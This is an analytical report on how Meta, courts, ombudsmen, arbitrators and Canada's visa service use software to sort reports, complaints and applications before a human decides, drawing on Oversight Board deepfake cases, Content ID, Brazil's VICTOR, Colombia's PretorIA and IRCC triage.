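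According to The Decoder, Meta trains its language models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may pick up the reviewers' habits, including bad ones. If the models take over more than 90 percent of some review work, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions with which to correct them. Meta was also switching the underlying model from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark at the same time. The switch may change which posts Meta removes, even when its rules stay the same.

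### The fake video of a Muslim campaigner

On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board decided a case in which Meta had reportedly closed both a user's report and the appeal automatically. The case concerned a young Muslim woman in Europe who volunteered for a group campaigning for better menstrual health education. She had given a television interview about women's health and the stigma that women and girls from ethnic minorities face.

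Users on several social media platforms later altered the footage to ridicule her. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the video in this case showed her introducing herself as the holder of a new official health post in her country. She then appeared to demonstrate how to stay in shape, exercise in a gym, and give advice about eating while she ate junk food. She had said none of this, and the interview had not covered diet or exercise. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* describes the video as one of a series of fakes mocking her, some of which drew tens of millions of views.

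A Facebook user reported the post, and Meta automatically closed the report and then the appeal, according to the Oversight Board's account in Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Meta never labelled the video as AI-generated. The user appealed to the Board, which selected the case on 18 June 2026.

Meta based its defence on the wording of its bullying rules, which protect private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery" and from statements that they are physically inferior. In Meta's view, the video contained no such statement, and the rule on manipulated imagery did not cover false portrayals of what someone had done or said. By this reading, the rules allowed a fake that showed her giving absurd health advice.

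The Board found that the video broke the rules on bullying and harassment and overturned the decision to leave it up. According to TechCentral.ie, it also asked Meta to widen its definition of unwanted manipulated imagery to protect private individuals more clearly from fakes that show them saying or doing things they didn't. Engadget reports that another recommendation that day was to prioritize likely AI content for review when users report it.

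Meta welcomed the decision the same day and promised to comply within seven days. It also said it would act on identical posts in the same context where technically and operationally possible. It had 60 days to answer the policy recommendations and took no position on them in its first reply.

Accounts of the case differ on what Meta did and how many recommendations the Board made. Engadget reports that Meta removed the video for bullying after the Board became involved, whereas Meta describes only a decision to leave it up, followed by a promise to carry out the ruling. Meta may have changed its mind while the case was pending. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine recommendations across this case and the councillor's, which the Board decided on the same day. TechCentral.ie counts twelve, nine of them in the councillor's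 case.

Meta's own process would have helped the campaigner only if Meta had adopted both of the Board's proposals. If Meta had only given the report priority, a reviewer following Meta's reading of the rule would have left the video up. Widening the rule alone would not have helped either, because the report would still have closed before anyone could apply it. Giving priority to likely AI content would also make reports about other posts wait longer, unless Meta added reviewers or used software to read more of them.

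### The fake video of a Scottish councillor

The companion case shows how the early stages can fail someone even when the person depicted makes the complaint. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The sound did not fully match her facial movements. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the video and the album containing it drew more than 5,000 views and over 50 comments.

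The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying. Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and no human reviewed the appeals either. The other person then went to the Board, which announced the case in May 2026, six months after the post.

When the Board raised the matter, Meta's staff reviewed the video and decided to leave it up. Meta gave its reasons in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). Meta's protection against manipulated imagery did not cover adult public figures. The company read the remark about refugees as a claim about some of them, not an attack on the whole group, and thought the video was meant as comedy and unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter.

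A majority of the Board held that the video broke the hateful conduct rule by accusing refugees as a group of serious sexual crime. The two people who complained had cited the bullying rule, but the Board agreed with Meta that this rule did not require removal. A reviewer who checked only the bullying rule would have correctly closed the complaint but left up a post that broke a different rule.

The ranking may also have worked against them. Meta has said it takes virality into account, and 5,000 views is very few on Facebook. Ranking by audience makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of people who see harmful posts, but a video seen by only a few thousand people can still do great harm to the person in it, particularly if those people include her neighbours and voters. The councillor called the use of her replicated voice "quite traumatic".

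The Board was divided. Some members thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. Another minority would have removed it also as misinformation. Disagreements like these affect what Meta's accuracy figures mean, because Meta tests its models by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers agreed with the company's position, a model that kept the councillor's video would count as correct, although the Board found that decision wrong.

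Some user reports went unread even before the current generation of language models. Global Freedom of Expression's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a case before Meta's Oversight Board about a photograph of a Syrian activist who had been physically attacked. A user reported the photograph several times, but no human moderator reviewed it. The Board suspected that Meta did not prioritize such violations. The Board's small selection of cases shows the same failure under several rules and over several years.

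Human review would have affected these cases differently. In the earlier bullying case, Meta removed the post as soon as its staff examined it, so the post had stayed up because the case had not been escalated to them. In the councillor's case, Meta's staff reached the same result as the automatic process. Better triage would have given her an earlier answer and perhaps a reason, but she would still have needed the Board to get the video removed.

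### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID has a narrower task than Meta's systems. Copyright owners who qualify for the program give YouTube copies of their songs, films or broadcasts. The software turns each copy into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with these fingerprints. A match shows that a video contains the same material, but the use may still be lawful. The uploader may have a licence or may be quoting the work for criticism or parody, which copyright law often permits.

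The owner decides in advance whether to respond to a match by blocking the video, collecting the advertising revenue, or leaving the video alone and receiving figures on who watches it. The software applies that choice at once by placing a claim on the video, usually before anyone has considered whether the use was lawful.

An uploader can dispute the claim. The dispute goes to the copyright owner, not to a YouTube reviewer. The owner has 30 days to release or uphold the claim, which expires if the owner does nothing. An uploader who loses can appeal, again to the owner, who then has seven days to respond. To keep the video off YouTube after an appeal, the owner must file a formal removal request under copyright law. The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and YouTube may then restore the video unless the owner starts a court case within a short period.

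Until that point, the human who reads the uploader's arguments works for the other side. Fuller's test requires more than a chance to write to one's opponent, so the early rounds are closer to negotiation than to adjudication. They are also risky for the uploader, because a formal removal request can lead to a copyright strike, and three strikes can result in the loss of the channel. An uploader with a good legal argument may reasonably prefer to give up the revenue from one video.

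The procedure does have one advantage over Meta's, because the person who objects wins if the copyright owner ignores the dispute, whereas the person who objected lost when Meta ignored the councillor's report. Content ID's deadline gives the copyright owner, who benefits from the claim, a reason to respond, but automatic closure gives Meta none. A platform could apply the same principle to some user reports, for example by hiding a reported fake of a private person if nobody reviewed it within two days. That would protect people like the campaigner, but it would also let anyone hide a genuine video by making a false report.

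In the first half of 2021, the first period for which YouTube published figures, copyright owners made about 722 million Content ID claims, more than 99 percent of them automatically. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million claims, or roughly one in 200. About 60 percent of those disputes, at least 2.2 million, ended in the uploader's favor. As with insurance appeals, the figures do not give an error rate for the claims that nobody disputed.

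### European records of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to explain each restriction they place on a user's content and send a copy of the explanation to a public database. The data therefore do not depend on what a platform chooses to publish. For each restriction, companies report whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. Researchers can use this information to separate posts that software found and a person removed from posts that software both found and removed. Truong and colleagues took their figures on takedown delays from this database.

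The platforms fill in the records themselves, and the database does not contain the posts. A researcher can count how many removals a company describes as automated but cannot check whether the removals were right, or how much attention a human reviewer gave them. Companies may also differ in which decisions they classify as partly or fully automated.

The larger gap is that the database records only restrictions, so it has no entry for a report that a platform closes without acting on the post. The first reports about the campaigner and the councillor would not appear in it. A high share of automated decisions in the database would show how platforms restrict posts, but not how many reports they closed unread.

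The same law allows users to take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, whether the platform removed their post or refused to remove someone else's. The body's decision does not bind the platform, unlike an Oversight Board ruling on a post. But these bodies accept ordinary disputes that the Board would be unlikely to select, and a person can examine a complaint that the platform has closed.

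To judge a dispute, the body needs to see the post, which often only the platform can supply. If the platform doesn't supply it, some bodies decide for the user by default. This stops a company from blocking a complaint by ignoring it, but makes the published results harder to interpret. Suppose a body decides 1,000 disputes. In 400 of them, the platform sends nothing and loses by default. The body examines the other 600 and overturns the platform's decision in 240. Its overall reversal rate is 64 percent, but only 40 percent among the cases it examined.

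## How are courts, arbitrators and complaint bodies using algorithms before a human decides?

Courts, arbitrators and complaint bodies use software to guide people through a claim, match new cases to earlier ones, flag cases that may need attention and, in at least one service, draft the decision. A human still gives the final ruling. These tools have become more attractive since chatbots made complaints much quicker to write than to read.

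### Longer complaints

In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that British public bodies were struggling with complaints written with AI. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and that most were now about ten times that, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The longest she knew of was 200 pages. The complaints covered matters such as missed bin collections and social care, and the AI-written text sometimes cited foreign law or included invented material.

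The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms in the UK, has had similar trouble. Its chief operating officer, Marc Harris (2026), wrote in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that, in a small sample, up to a third of the replies to its initial assessments appeared to rely heavily on AI. In the most extreme cases, claims management companies and lawyers, some of whom charge consumers large fees, answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Harris also saw benefits, especially for people who find it hard to write or organise their thoughts.

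Staff at South Africa's National Financial Ombud used to decide whether to investigate a complaint after reading a paragraph or two. They now receive complaints of 150 or even 200 pages, and financial firms use AI to write their replies, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*. The office was already busy, having received nearly 36,000 complaints and resolved 28,000 between March and December 2024.

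Most of this evidence comes from estimates by people who handle complaints, and some of the counts are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5 percent above the previous record. New single-claimant cases at employment tribunals rose 28 percent in a year, to 14,000 between April and June 2026, though the rise may have several causes. But if complaints grow from two pages to twenty, an office has ten times as much to read even when the number of complaints stays the same.

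In American federal courts, many more people are suing without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that, excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented cases rose 62 percent between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, while represented cases fell 3 percent. California's small claims courts saw no rise. Lawyers are not allowed to appear there and the claim is a one-page form, so there is little drafting for a chatbot to do. The extra cases seem to create more work for the federal courts. *Pro Se Automation*, a working paper by Shah and Levy, counts the documents and orders recorded in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. The total per court in 2025 was 158 percent above its average before AI.

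### How many complaints involve AI?

KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on *Detection Objection* (2026), a Stanford University study that its researchers believe is the first to try to measure AI use in American state trial courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022.

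The result depends heavily on the method. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Detectors look for habits of wording, and legal documents give them less evidence because they use a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases.

To calibrate the detectors, the researchers collected court filings with invented citations, which they could be confident involved AI. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. As a simplified example, suppose a detector gives high scores to 80 percent of known AI filings and 5 percent of older ones. If it gives high scores to 35 percent of new complaints, about 40 percent of them probably involve AI (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.35). The calculation estimates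 how many complaints involve AI, but a court can't use it to identify which ones.

The researchers call their estimates conservative. Lawyers and litigants who leave invented cases in a filing may also edit less than others, so the method could miss carefully rewritten AI text.

La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA* reports the study's finding that, excluding debt collection, 38 percent of complaints in Santa Clara and 36 percent in San Francisco showed signs of AI. In Santa Clara, the share was 72 percent among people without lawyers and 34 percent among lawyers, as Law360 also reports. If all three Santa Clara figures cover the same complaints, people without lawyers filed about one in ten of them, and lawyers filed roughly four-fifths of those that showed signs of AI.

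Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints, and it flagged more than 18 percent of those from 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test they relied on did not use legal text, and that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) combines three features of the text and compares recent federal complaints with those from before generative AI, but this also measures AI use only indirectly.

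It is even harder to tell whether AI has increased the total number of state cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Contract disputes generally include debt collection cases, in which the Stanford group found almost no AI, according to La Gaceta. Chatbots may therefore explain little of the rise.

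### Why length and polish say less about merit

Before chatbots, writing a detailed complaint took time, research and some expertise. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes that effort as a natural filter on spurious complaints. The filter was unfair because it also stopped people with good claims but little time or education, though it did give staff a rough clue about whether a complaint was genuine.

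Suppose that 10 percent of complaints are well founded and that, before chatbots, 80 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest were well written. About 18 percent of well-written complaints would then have been well founded, nearly twice the overall rate. If chatbots raised the well-written shares to 95 and 90 percent, only about 10.5 percent of well-written complaints would be well founded, so staff could infer almost nothing about merit from good writing. Triage software that had learned from older complaints to associate good writing with merit would overrate large numbers of well-written complaints.

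The opposite rule, putting complaints with signs of AI last, would also work badly. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes research by Cohen-Sasson, who found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6 percent of those without. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the first group and 8.4 percent of the second. Nearly 39 percent of complaints with signs of AI still avoided dismissal. The comparison also does not show that using AI damages a case, because chatbots may encourage people with weaker cases to file.

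In Santa Clara, such a rule would burden people without lawyers most. National Law Review advises organisations that AI use does not show that a complaint lacks merit, and that they should handle it like any other. The British information regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of freedom of information requests. Lawyers read its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) as telling authorities to help people refine AI-generated requests, not to refuse them.

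### How complaint bodies are responding

According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, some ombudsmen have limited the length of complaints or introduced online forms that restrict attachments, and some councils are considering using AI to summarise long letters and draft first replies. Forms reduce reading without ranking complaints, but they can leave out facts that nobody thought to ask about, as Meta's reporting categories did. With summaries, the full complaint stays on file, but a busy official may read only the summary.

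Local Government Lawyer cites a report that around 40 English schools use a platform with AI to log and categorise complaints. Harris says the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions "will remain human", but warns that financial firms' automated systems could filter out complex cases or miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. A customer who gives up after a firm's software misdirects the complaint would not benefit from human decisions at the ombudsman.

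According to *AI Intelligence in State Courts*, a set of slides from the South Dakota Unified Judicial System, 42 percent of filings in Palm Beach County, Florida, receive no human review, and nine bots do the work of 45 full-time employees. Much of that work may be simple record-keeping, and the figures do not show how often the bots make mistakes.

### VICTOR in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal receives tens of thousands of appeals a year. It takes up a constitutional question in an ordinary appeal only if the question has "general repercussion", meaning that the answer matters beyond the parties. The tribunal gives each such question a theme number, and lower courts apply its answer to similar cases. Staff therefore have to compare new appeals with a list of more than a thousand themes.

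VICTOR, which the tribunal developed with the University of Brasília from 2018, was designed to make the first comparison between an appeal and the most common themes. It converts scanned pages into text, separates and labels the documents, and suggests which of those themes the appeal raises. Staff see the suggestion along with the file, and a judge is responsible for the order that follows. If the theme fits, the tribunal can send the appeal back to the lower court.

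The theme determines which precedent applies, although the software does not predict who should win. Suppose a pensioner's appeal resembles an existing theme but differs in one decisive fact. If VICTOR suggests that theme and the staff accept it, the lower court may apply a ruling that does not address her argument. The tribunal has generally not allowed appeals against orders returning cases in this way, so she may have to raise the mistake with the lower court.

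In 2020, Luz de Araujo and colleagues published the project's research data, which covers about 45,000 appeals and 4.6 million pages, and used it to test several ways of labelling documents and assigning themes. The software did better when it read all the pages than when it read only the most informative ones, contrary to what the court's experts expected. The tests measured agreement with existing labels, so they do not show how often VICTOR suggests the wrong theme in daily use or how often staff notice.

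The tribunal has said that VICTOR takes about five seconds to do work that took its staff an average of 44 minutes. This is the tribunal's own figure, and it excludes the time needed to check the result.

In 2023 the tribunal still listed VICTOR, which helps determine how staff route appeals, among its tools. That year it also added VitórIA, which groups similar cases. In December 2024 it introduced MARIA, a generative AI tool that drafts some of the material a judge may read about an appeal, including summaries and case reports.

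### PretorIA in Colombia

Colombians can ask any judge to protect a fundamental right through a fast procedure called a *tutela*, for example when an insurer refuses treatment. Every final tutela judgment goes to the Constitutional Court, which decides whether to review it. The court received more than 600,000 in 2019 and reviews only a few hundred in a typical year.

PretorIA, which the court introduced in 2020, searches these judgments, labels them using categories the court defined, and produces statistics. The court began with health cases. Staff can use the labels to find judgments on a specific issue, such as children who were refused a particular treatment. Staff see the search results and statistics alongside the judgments and the summaries people prepare. A panel of judges makes the selection.

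An earlier pilot, Prometea, was more ambitious. Its developers said it could pick out urgent cases from about 2,000 files within minutes, compared with months for a person. Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA y la automatización del procesamiento de causas de derechos humanos*, traced how the court moved from that pilot to a narrower tool for search, labelling and statistics. Their study is independent of the court and describes the tool's design and risks, but it does not measure accuracy.

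The main risk is low recall. If PretorIA fails to label a judgment about an urgent medical refusal, staff who search by that label will not find it, though they may find it another way. The claimant has still had a decision from a human judge, unlike the people whose reports Meta closed unread. Individual Constitutional Court judges and the national ombudsman can ask the court to reconsider a case it passed over, but they have to know about the case, and few people can follow hundreds of thousands of judgments.

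There appears to be no published figure for how many judgments PretorIA labels wrongly. There is also little public information about how it is used now, so it is unclear how much the selection staff rely on it.

### The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public tribunal that works mainly online, began in 2016 with disputes in shared-ownership apartment buildings and added small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in 2017. It has since taken on some vehicle accident claims and, from 2024, complaints about intimate images shared without consent.

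A person usually starts with the Solution Explorer, a free questionnaire. For example, someone whose ceiling was damaged by a neighbour's leak answers questions about the building, the damage and what has happened so far. The software then explains the relevant law, offers template letters, and points to the right application form if the problem continues. It follows branching rules written by lawyers and other experts, and does not learn from past cases or score the claim.

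After someone applies, the parties can negotiate, usually with help from a human case manager. If they cannot agree, a tribunal member reads their evidence and arguments, decides the dispute and publishes reasons. The member does not receive a recommendation from the Solution Explorer. This process is closer to Fuller's idea of adjudication than most hybrid systems are, because software helps people present their arguments and a human has a duty to consider them.

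Guided intake may also suit an office that receives long complaints written with AI, because specific questions about dates, amounts and the result the person wants leave less room for 150 pages of legal argument. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* offers some indirect support. It found no surge in California small claims, where people file on a one-page form, but it did not compare different forms in the same court.

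The questionnaire can still affect who gets a hearing. A tenant who misunderstands one question may leave, believing the tribunal cannot help. The tribunal has recorded far more uses of the Solution Explorer than applications. Some of the people who never applied will have solved their problem with a letter, and others will have given up on a good claim, but the usage figures do not separate the two groups.

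The tribunal publishes its caseload, how long cases take and the results of its user surveys. The surveys are useful evidence about service, but they come from the tribunal and mostly reach people who got as far as a case. There appears to be no published error rate for the questionnaire, such as how often it steers people away from claims they could have brought.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

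The American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and want a decision based only on documents. The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

Suppose a subcontractor claims 40,000 dollars for extra work and the contractor says it never approved the work. Both upload their documents. The software summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties can check whether the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft against the file, can change it, and issues the final award.

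The chance to correct the summary is an advantage. If the software overlooks an email that approved the extra work, the subcontractor can point that out before the mistake affects the award. The Instagram users whose reports did not mention consent had no such chance.

The human reviewer matters because American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is usually not enough. If the arbitrator accepts a draft that misreads the contract, the losing party may have no remedy.

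The association promised faster and cheaper awards, but at launch these savings were forecasts. It planned to extend the service to other kinds of disputes in 2026. There appear to be no published figures on how often arbitrators change the drafts, and such figures would be as hard to interpret as any other reversal rate. A better test would be to give the same files to arbitrators who had not seen the drafts and compare the awards.

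### How close the software comes to the merits

| System | Question the software answers | What can go wrong | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Which information and form fit this problem? | Someone drops a good claim | Case times and user surveys |
| PretorIA | Which categories fit this judgment? | The court overlooks an urgent case | Independent study of the design |
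| VICTOR | Which known legal question does this appeal raise? | A lower court applies the wrong precedent | Developers' tests on labelled appeals |
| AI arbitrator | Who should win, and how much? | The arbitrator signs a wrong award | Forecasts of time and cost savings |

Of the four systems, the AI arbitrator comes closest to deciding the merits, but it is not necessarily the riskiest, because both sides choose it and a human reviews every award. PretorIA has a much smaller role in each case, but the judges who use it never examine most judgments closely. The EU's AI Act distinguishes software that helps judges apply the law from software for purely administrative tasks, but sorting can determine which law a court applies, as VICTOR shows.

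Claims about time saved can also conflict with the promise of human review. Suppose an arbitrator normally spends six hours reading a file and four writing the award. If software drafts the award and the arbitrator still reads the whole file, the software can save at most four hours. Any larger saving has to come from reading less of the file, the stage at which missing a document is most likely to matter. Experiments on judges can help show whether people catch such mistakes.

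### UNESCO and the right to a human judge

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, launched guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. The guidelines, which do not bind governments, set out 15 principles, including human oversight and the ability to contest decisions, and cover AI systems from design to use. In UNESCO's 2024 survey of people working in judicial systems, 44 percent had used AI tools for work but only 9 percent had received any training or information about AI, according to HackerNoon.

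Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, believes that a fair and independent tribunal requires access to a human judge and that the right to counsel means a human lawyer, HackerNoon reports. She also wants courts to assess the possible harms of AI, and whether a less risky solution exists, before they adopt it.

Her second point applies even where a human makes every final decision. A court with too many long complaints could try a shorter form or hire more staff before using software to choose which complaints a judge reads. Her first point is harder to apply to a draft award, because the same signed document could come from an arbitrator who read the whole file and reached an independent view or from one who only checked the draft for obvious errors. Only the first arbitrator gives the parties much of what a human judge is supposed to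 provide.

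## What happens when algorithms sort visa applications and insurance claims?

When algorithms sort visa applications and insurance claims, routine requests tend to go through quickly and the rest wait for a person who may refuse them. The software helps determine who faces a full review, how long they wait and sometimes what the reviewer sees, all before the refusal that begins the dispute. Governments and insurers often stress that only a human can refuse. Canada's visitor visa system is one of the best-documented examples. Much of what is known about American health insurers' use of these algorithms comes from journalists and allegations in lawsuits.

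### Canada's three tiers

A person who needs a visa to visit Canada must pass two checks. The eligibility check is mainly about whether the person has a genuine reason to visit and will leave on time. The admissibility check covers matters such as security, criminal records and health. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, automates part of the eligibility check.

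IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, says that the department began in 2018 with two models for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both and added a third for all other countries.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how the original pilot worked. Rules written by experienced officers first picked out applications that needed individual attention, such as one for a child travelling alone, who would need a consent letter. The remaining applications went through a second set of rules, derived from past cases by machine learning. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, these rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant that ends in a predicted approval or refusal.

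The software then placed each application in one of three tiers. Tier 1 held the simplest applications, such as those from returning visitors with a good travel history, and the software approved eligibility for these without an officer. Officers decided eligibility for Tier 2, which held applications of medium complexity, and Tier 3, which held the most complex. In all three tiers, an officer checked the applicant's admissibility and made the final decision.

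The software can make a favourable finding but cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the software made eligibility checks 87 percent faster for simple applications. The figure does not cover the admissibility check or the time an application spends waiting.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the triage system separately from two other tools that people often confuse with it.

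| Tool | What it does | Who uses the results |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa triage | Sorts applications and approves eligibility in routine ones | Officers, who receive the sorted applications |
| Chinook | Displays application details in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals | The officer deciding the application |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | Compares new applications with patterns found in past fraud and other misuse | Risk assessment staff, who may investigate |

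### Does hiding the rules remove their influence?

IRCC does not show officers the triage rules or the software's analysis of an application, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the department's published impact assessments. This should make it harder for an officer to defer to the software.

But officers can still infer part of the result. During the pilot, IRCC told them not to reopen the eligibility finding on a Tier 1 application unless new information came up, so they had to know which applications the software had approved. An application that arrived without an approval had probably been placed in a higher tier or picked out by the officers' own rules.

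One of IRCC's quality checks made this signal slightly less reliable. Each day, officers fully reviewed 10 percent of Tier 1 applications without knowing that the software had approved them. If 400 out of 1,000 applications were in Tier 1, officers would fully review 40 of those along with the other 600. An officer who opened one of these 640 applications could still be about 94 percent sure that the software had not approved it.

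IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automated approval as a reason to refuse an application. The training may work, and the department could test it by giving matched applications to two groups of officers and telling only one group that the software had not approved them.

Even if officers could infer nothing from an applicant's tier, the tier would still affect who is exposed to human error, although the software itself refuses nobody. If officers wrongly refused 5 percent of people who would have gone home on time, they would refuse 500 of every 10,000 such people in Tiers 2 and 3. Equally deserving people in Tier 1 would largely avoid that risk because no officer normally reconsiders their eligibility.

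This does not make people in Tiers 2 and 3 worse off than before the software, when officers reviewed everyone. They may even benefit if IRCC has officers spend the time saved on their applications.

The daily check covers only Tier 1, so it cannot settle the matter. Nalbandian reports that officers agreed with the software's approvals at least 99 percent of the time until February 2020. This is good evidence that the software rarely approved people whom officers would have refused, but it doesn't show how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 deserved the faster route, or how many of them officers wrongly refused.

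The software also learned from earlier decisions, which may have been unfair, a concern the Bellissimo Law Group raised in a brief to Parliament. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* notes that in 2022 a parliamentary committee found racial bias to be a factor in low study permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans, which had fallen as low as 27 percent. Study permits are a different program, so this does not show that the visitor visa models are biased. But it is a good reason to compare the triage system's results by nationality, and New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has done so.

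### The official impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2020, requires federal departments to assess many of the systems they use to make or support decisions about people. A department fills in a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels require more safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds that safeguards do not lower a project's level.

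The visitor visa system received a Level II rating, "moderate impact". According to Das and colleagues, this level requires measures including peer review, basic bias testing and a way for humans to override the system. In the same assessment, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the immigration rules.

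That reasoning assumes a favourable finding is harmless because it benefits the recipient, and leaves out the people who do not receive one and therefore face a longer review. IRCC also described the effects of a refusal as reversible. An applicant can apply again, but a visa granted on the second attempt may come too late for a wedding or funeral.

The questionnaire gives little room to explain such effects. Das and colleagues counted 65 questions about risk, and only nine asked for a long written answer. The assessment describes tests for bias, but many of the supporting documents are not public.

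The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method and called it "excellent". It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. Nalbandian objected that one part of the government had assessed another, and recommended an outside review. The council also looked much more at how IRCC built the model than at how officers decided the applications the model sent them.

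A larger gap is that some triage tools need no assessment at all. IRCC says the requirement does not apply to tools that neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. It lists the assessment as "not required" for study permit triage, which assigns applications to officers. The visitor visa triage got an assessment because it is part of a model that also approves eligibility. A tool that only sorted people into fast and slow queues could be exempt, even if the slow queue took months longer.

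### What applicants know

Das and colleagues compared IRCC's assessment and the research council's review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers then read the groups closely. Three of the 42 topics were specifically about visitor and similar temporary visas, and they made up about 5 percent of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

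One user posted about a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover in Canada. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, and the officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. The study's title comes from a question in the post, "Is this not enough?" Other users tried to work out how much money an applicant should show, whether owning property helped, and whether a US visa would speed things up.

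The researchers identified three asymmetries between the official account and applicants' experience. The first, which they call epistemic, is unequal access to the reasoning. Officials and reviewers can inspect the decision tree, but applicants have to guess the criteria from other people's results.

Applicants encounter the same system from different countries, with different passports and travel histories, and many suspected that nationality affected their treatment. The posts cannot prove that it did, but country does matter in at least one respect, since IRCC uses one model for China, another for India and a third for everywhere else.

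The third asymmetry, which the researchers call temporal-relational, concerns waiting. A delay of a few months may matter little to IRCC but be decisive for a family. One woman had applied for visas for her parents and brother, and IRCC refused them. She then learned she was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. People who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post than people who got their visas quickly, and the collection excludes deleted posts. Most importantly, the users did not know which tier they had been in. The study therefore offers much stronger evidence of what applicants do not know than of how the software affected them, and it cannot show that triage caused any particular refusal or delay.

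IRCC keeps the rules internal to help prevent fraud, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Das and colleagues themselves warn that applicants who guess at the criteria may present their circumstances misleadingly. But some criteria are hard to fake, such as one IRCC (2022) has already disclosed: a routine application may come from someone it approved to visit in the past ten years, which it can check in its own records. IRCC could also tell applicants which tier they were in without publishing every rule.

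People currently have little chance to object to the sorting. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification and that the records contain no simple note showing whether automated triage played a role. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, but neither helps someone who is still waiting.

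### Chinook in the Federal Court

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court to review the decision. The best-known challenges there to processing technology have concerned Chinook, a tool that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced in 2018. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a way to display information more clearly, without AI or a decision-making algorithm. Chinook can still influence a refusal because it affects what officers look at and provides them with ready-made reasons.

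The court has generally asked whether the officer's decision was reasonable, and has paid much less attention to the software. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces this approach through several cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that AI had helped refuse his work permit. The judge considered this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. In *Raja* (Federal Court, 2023), decided soon afterwards, another applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the process unfair, but he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to miss anything important.

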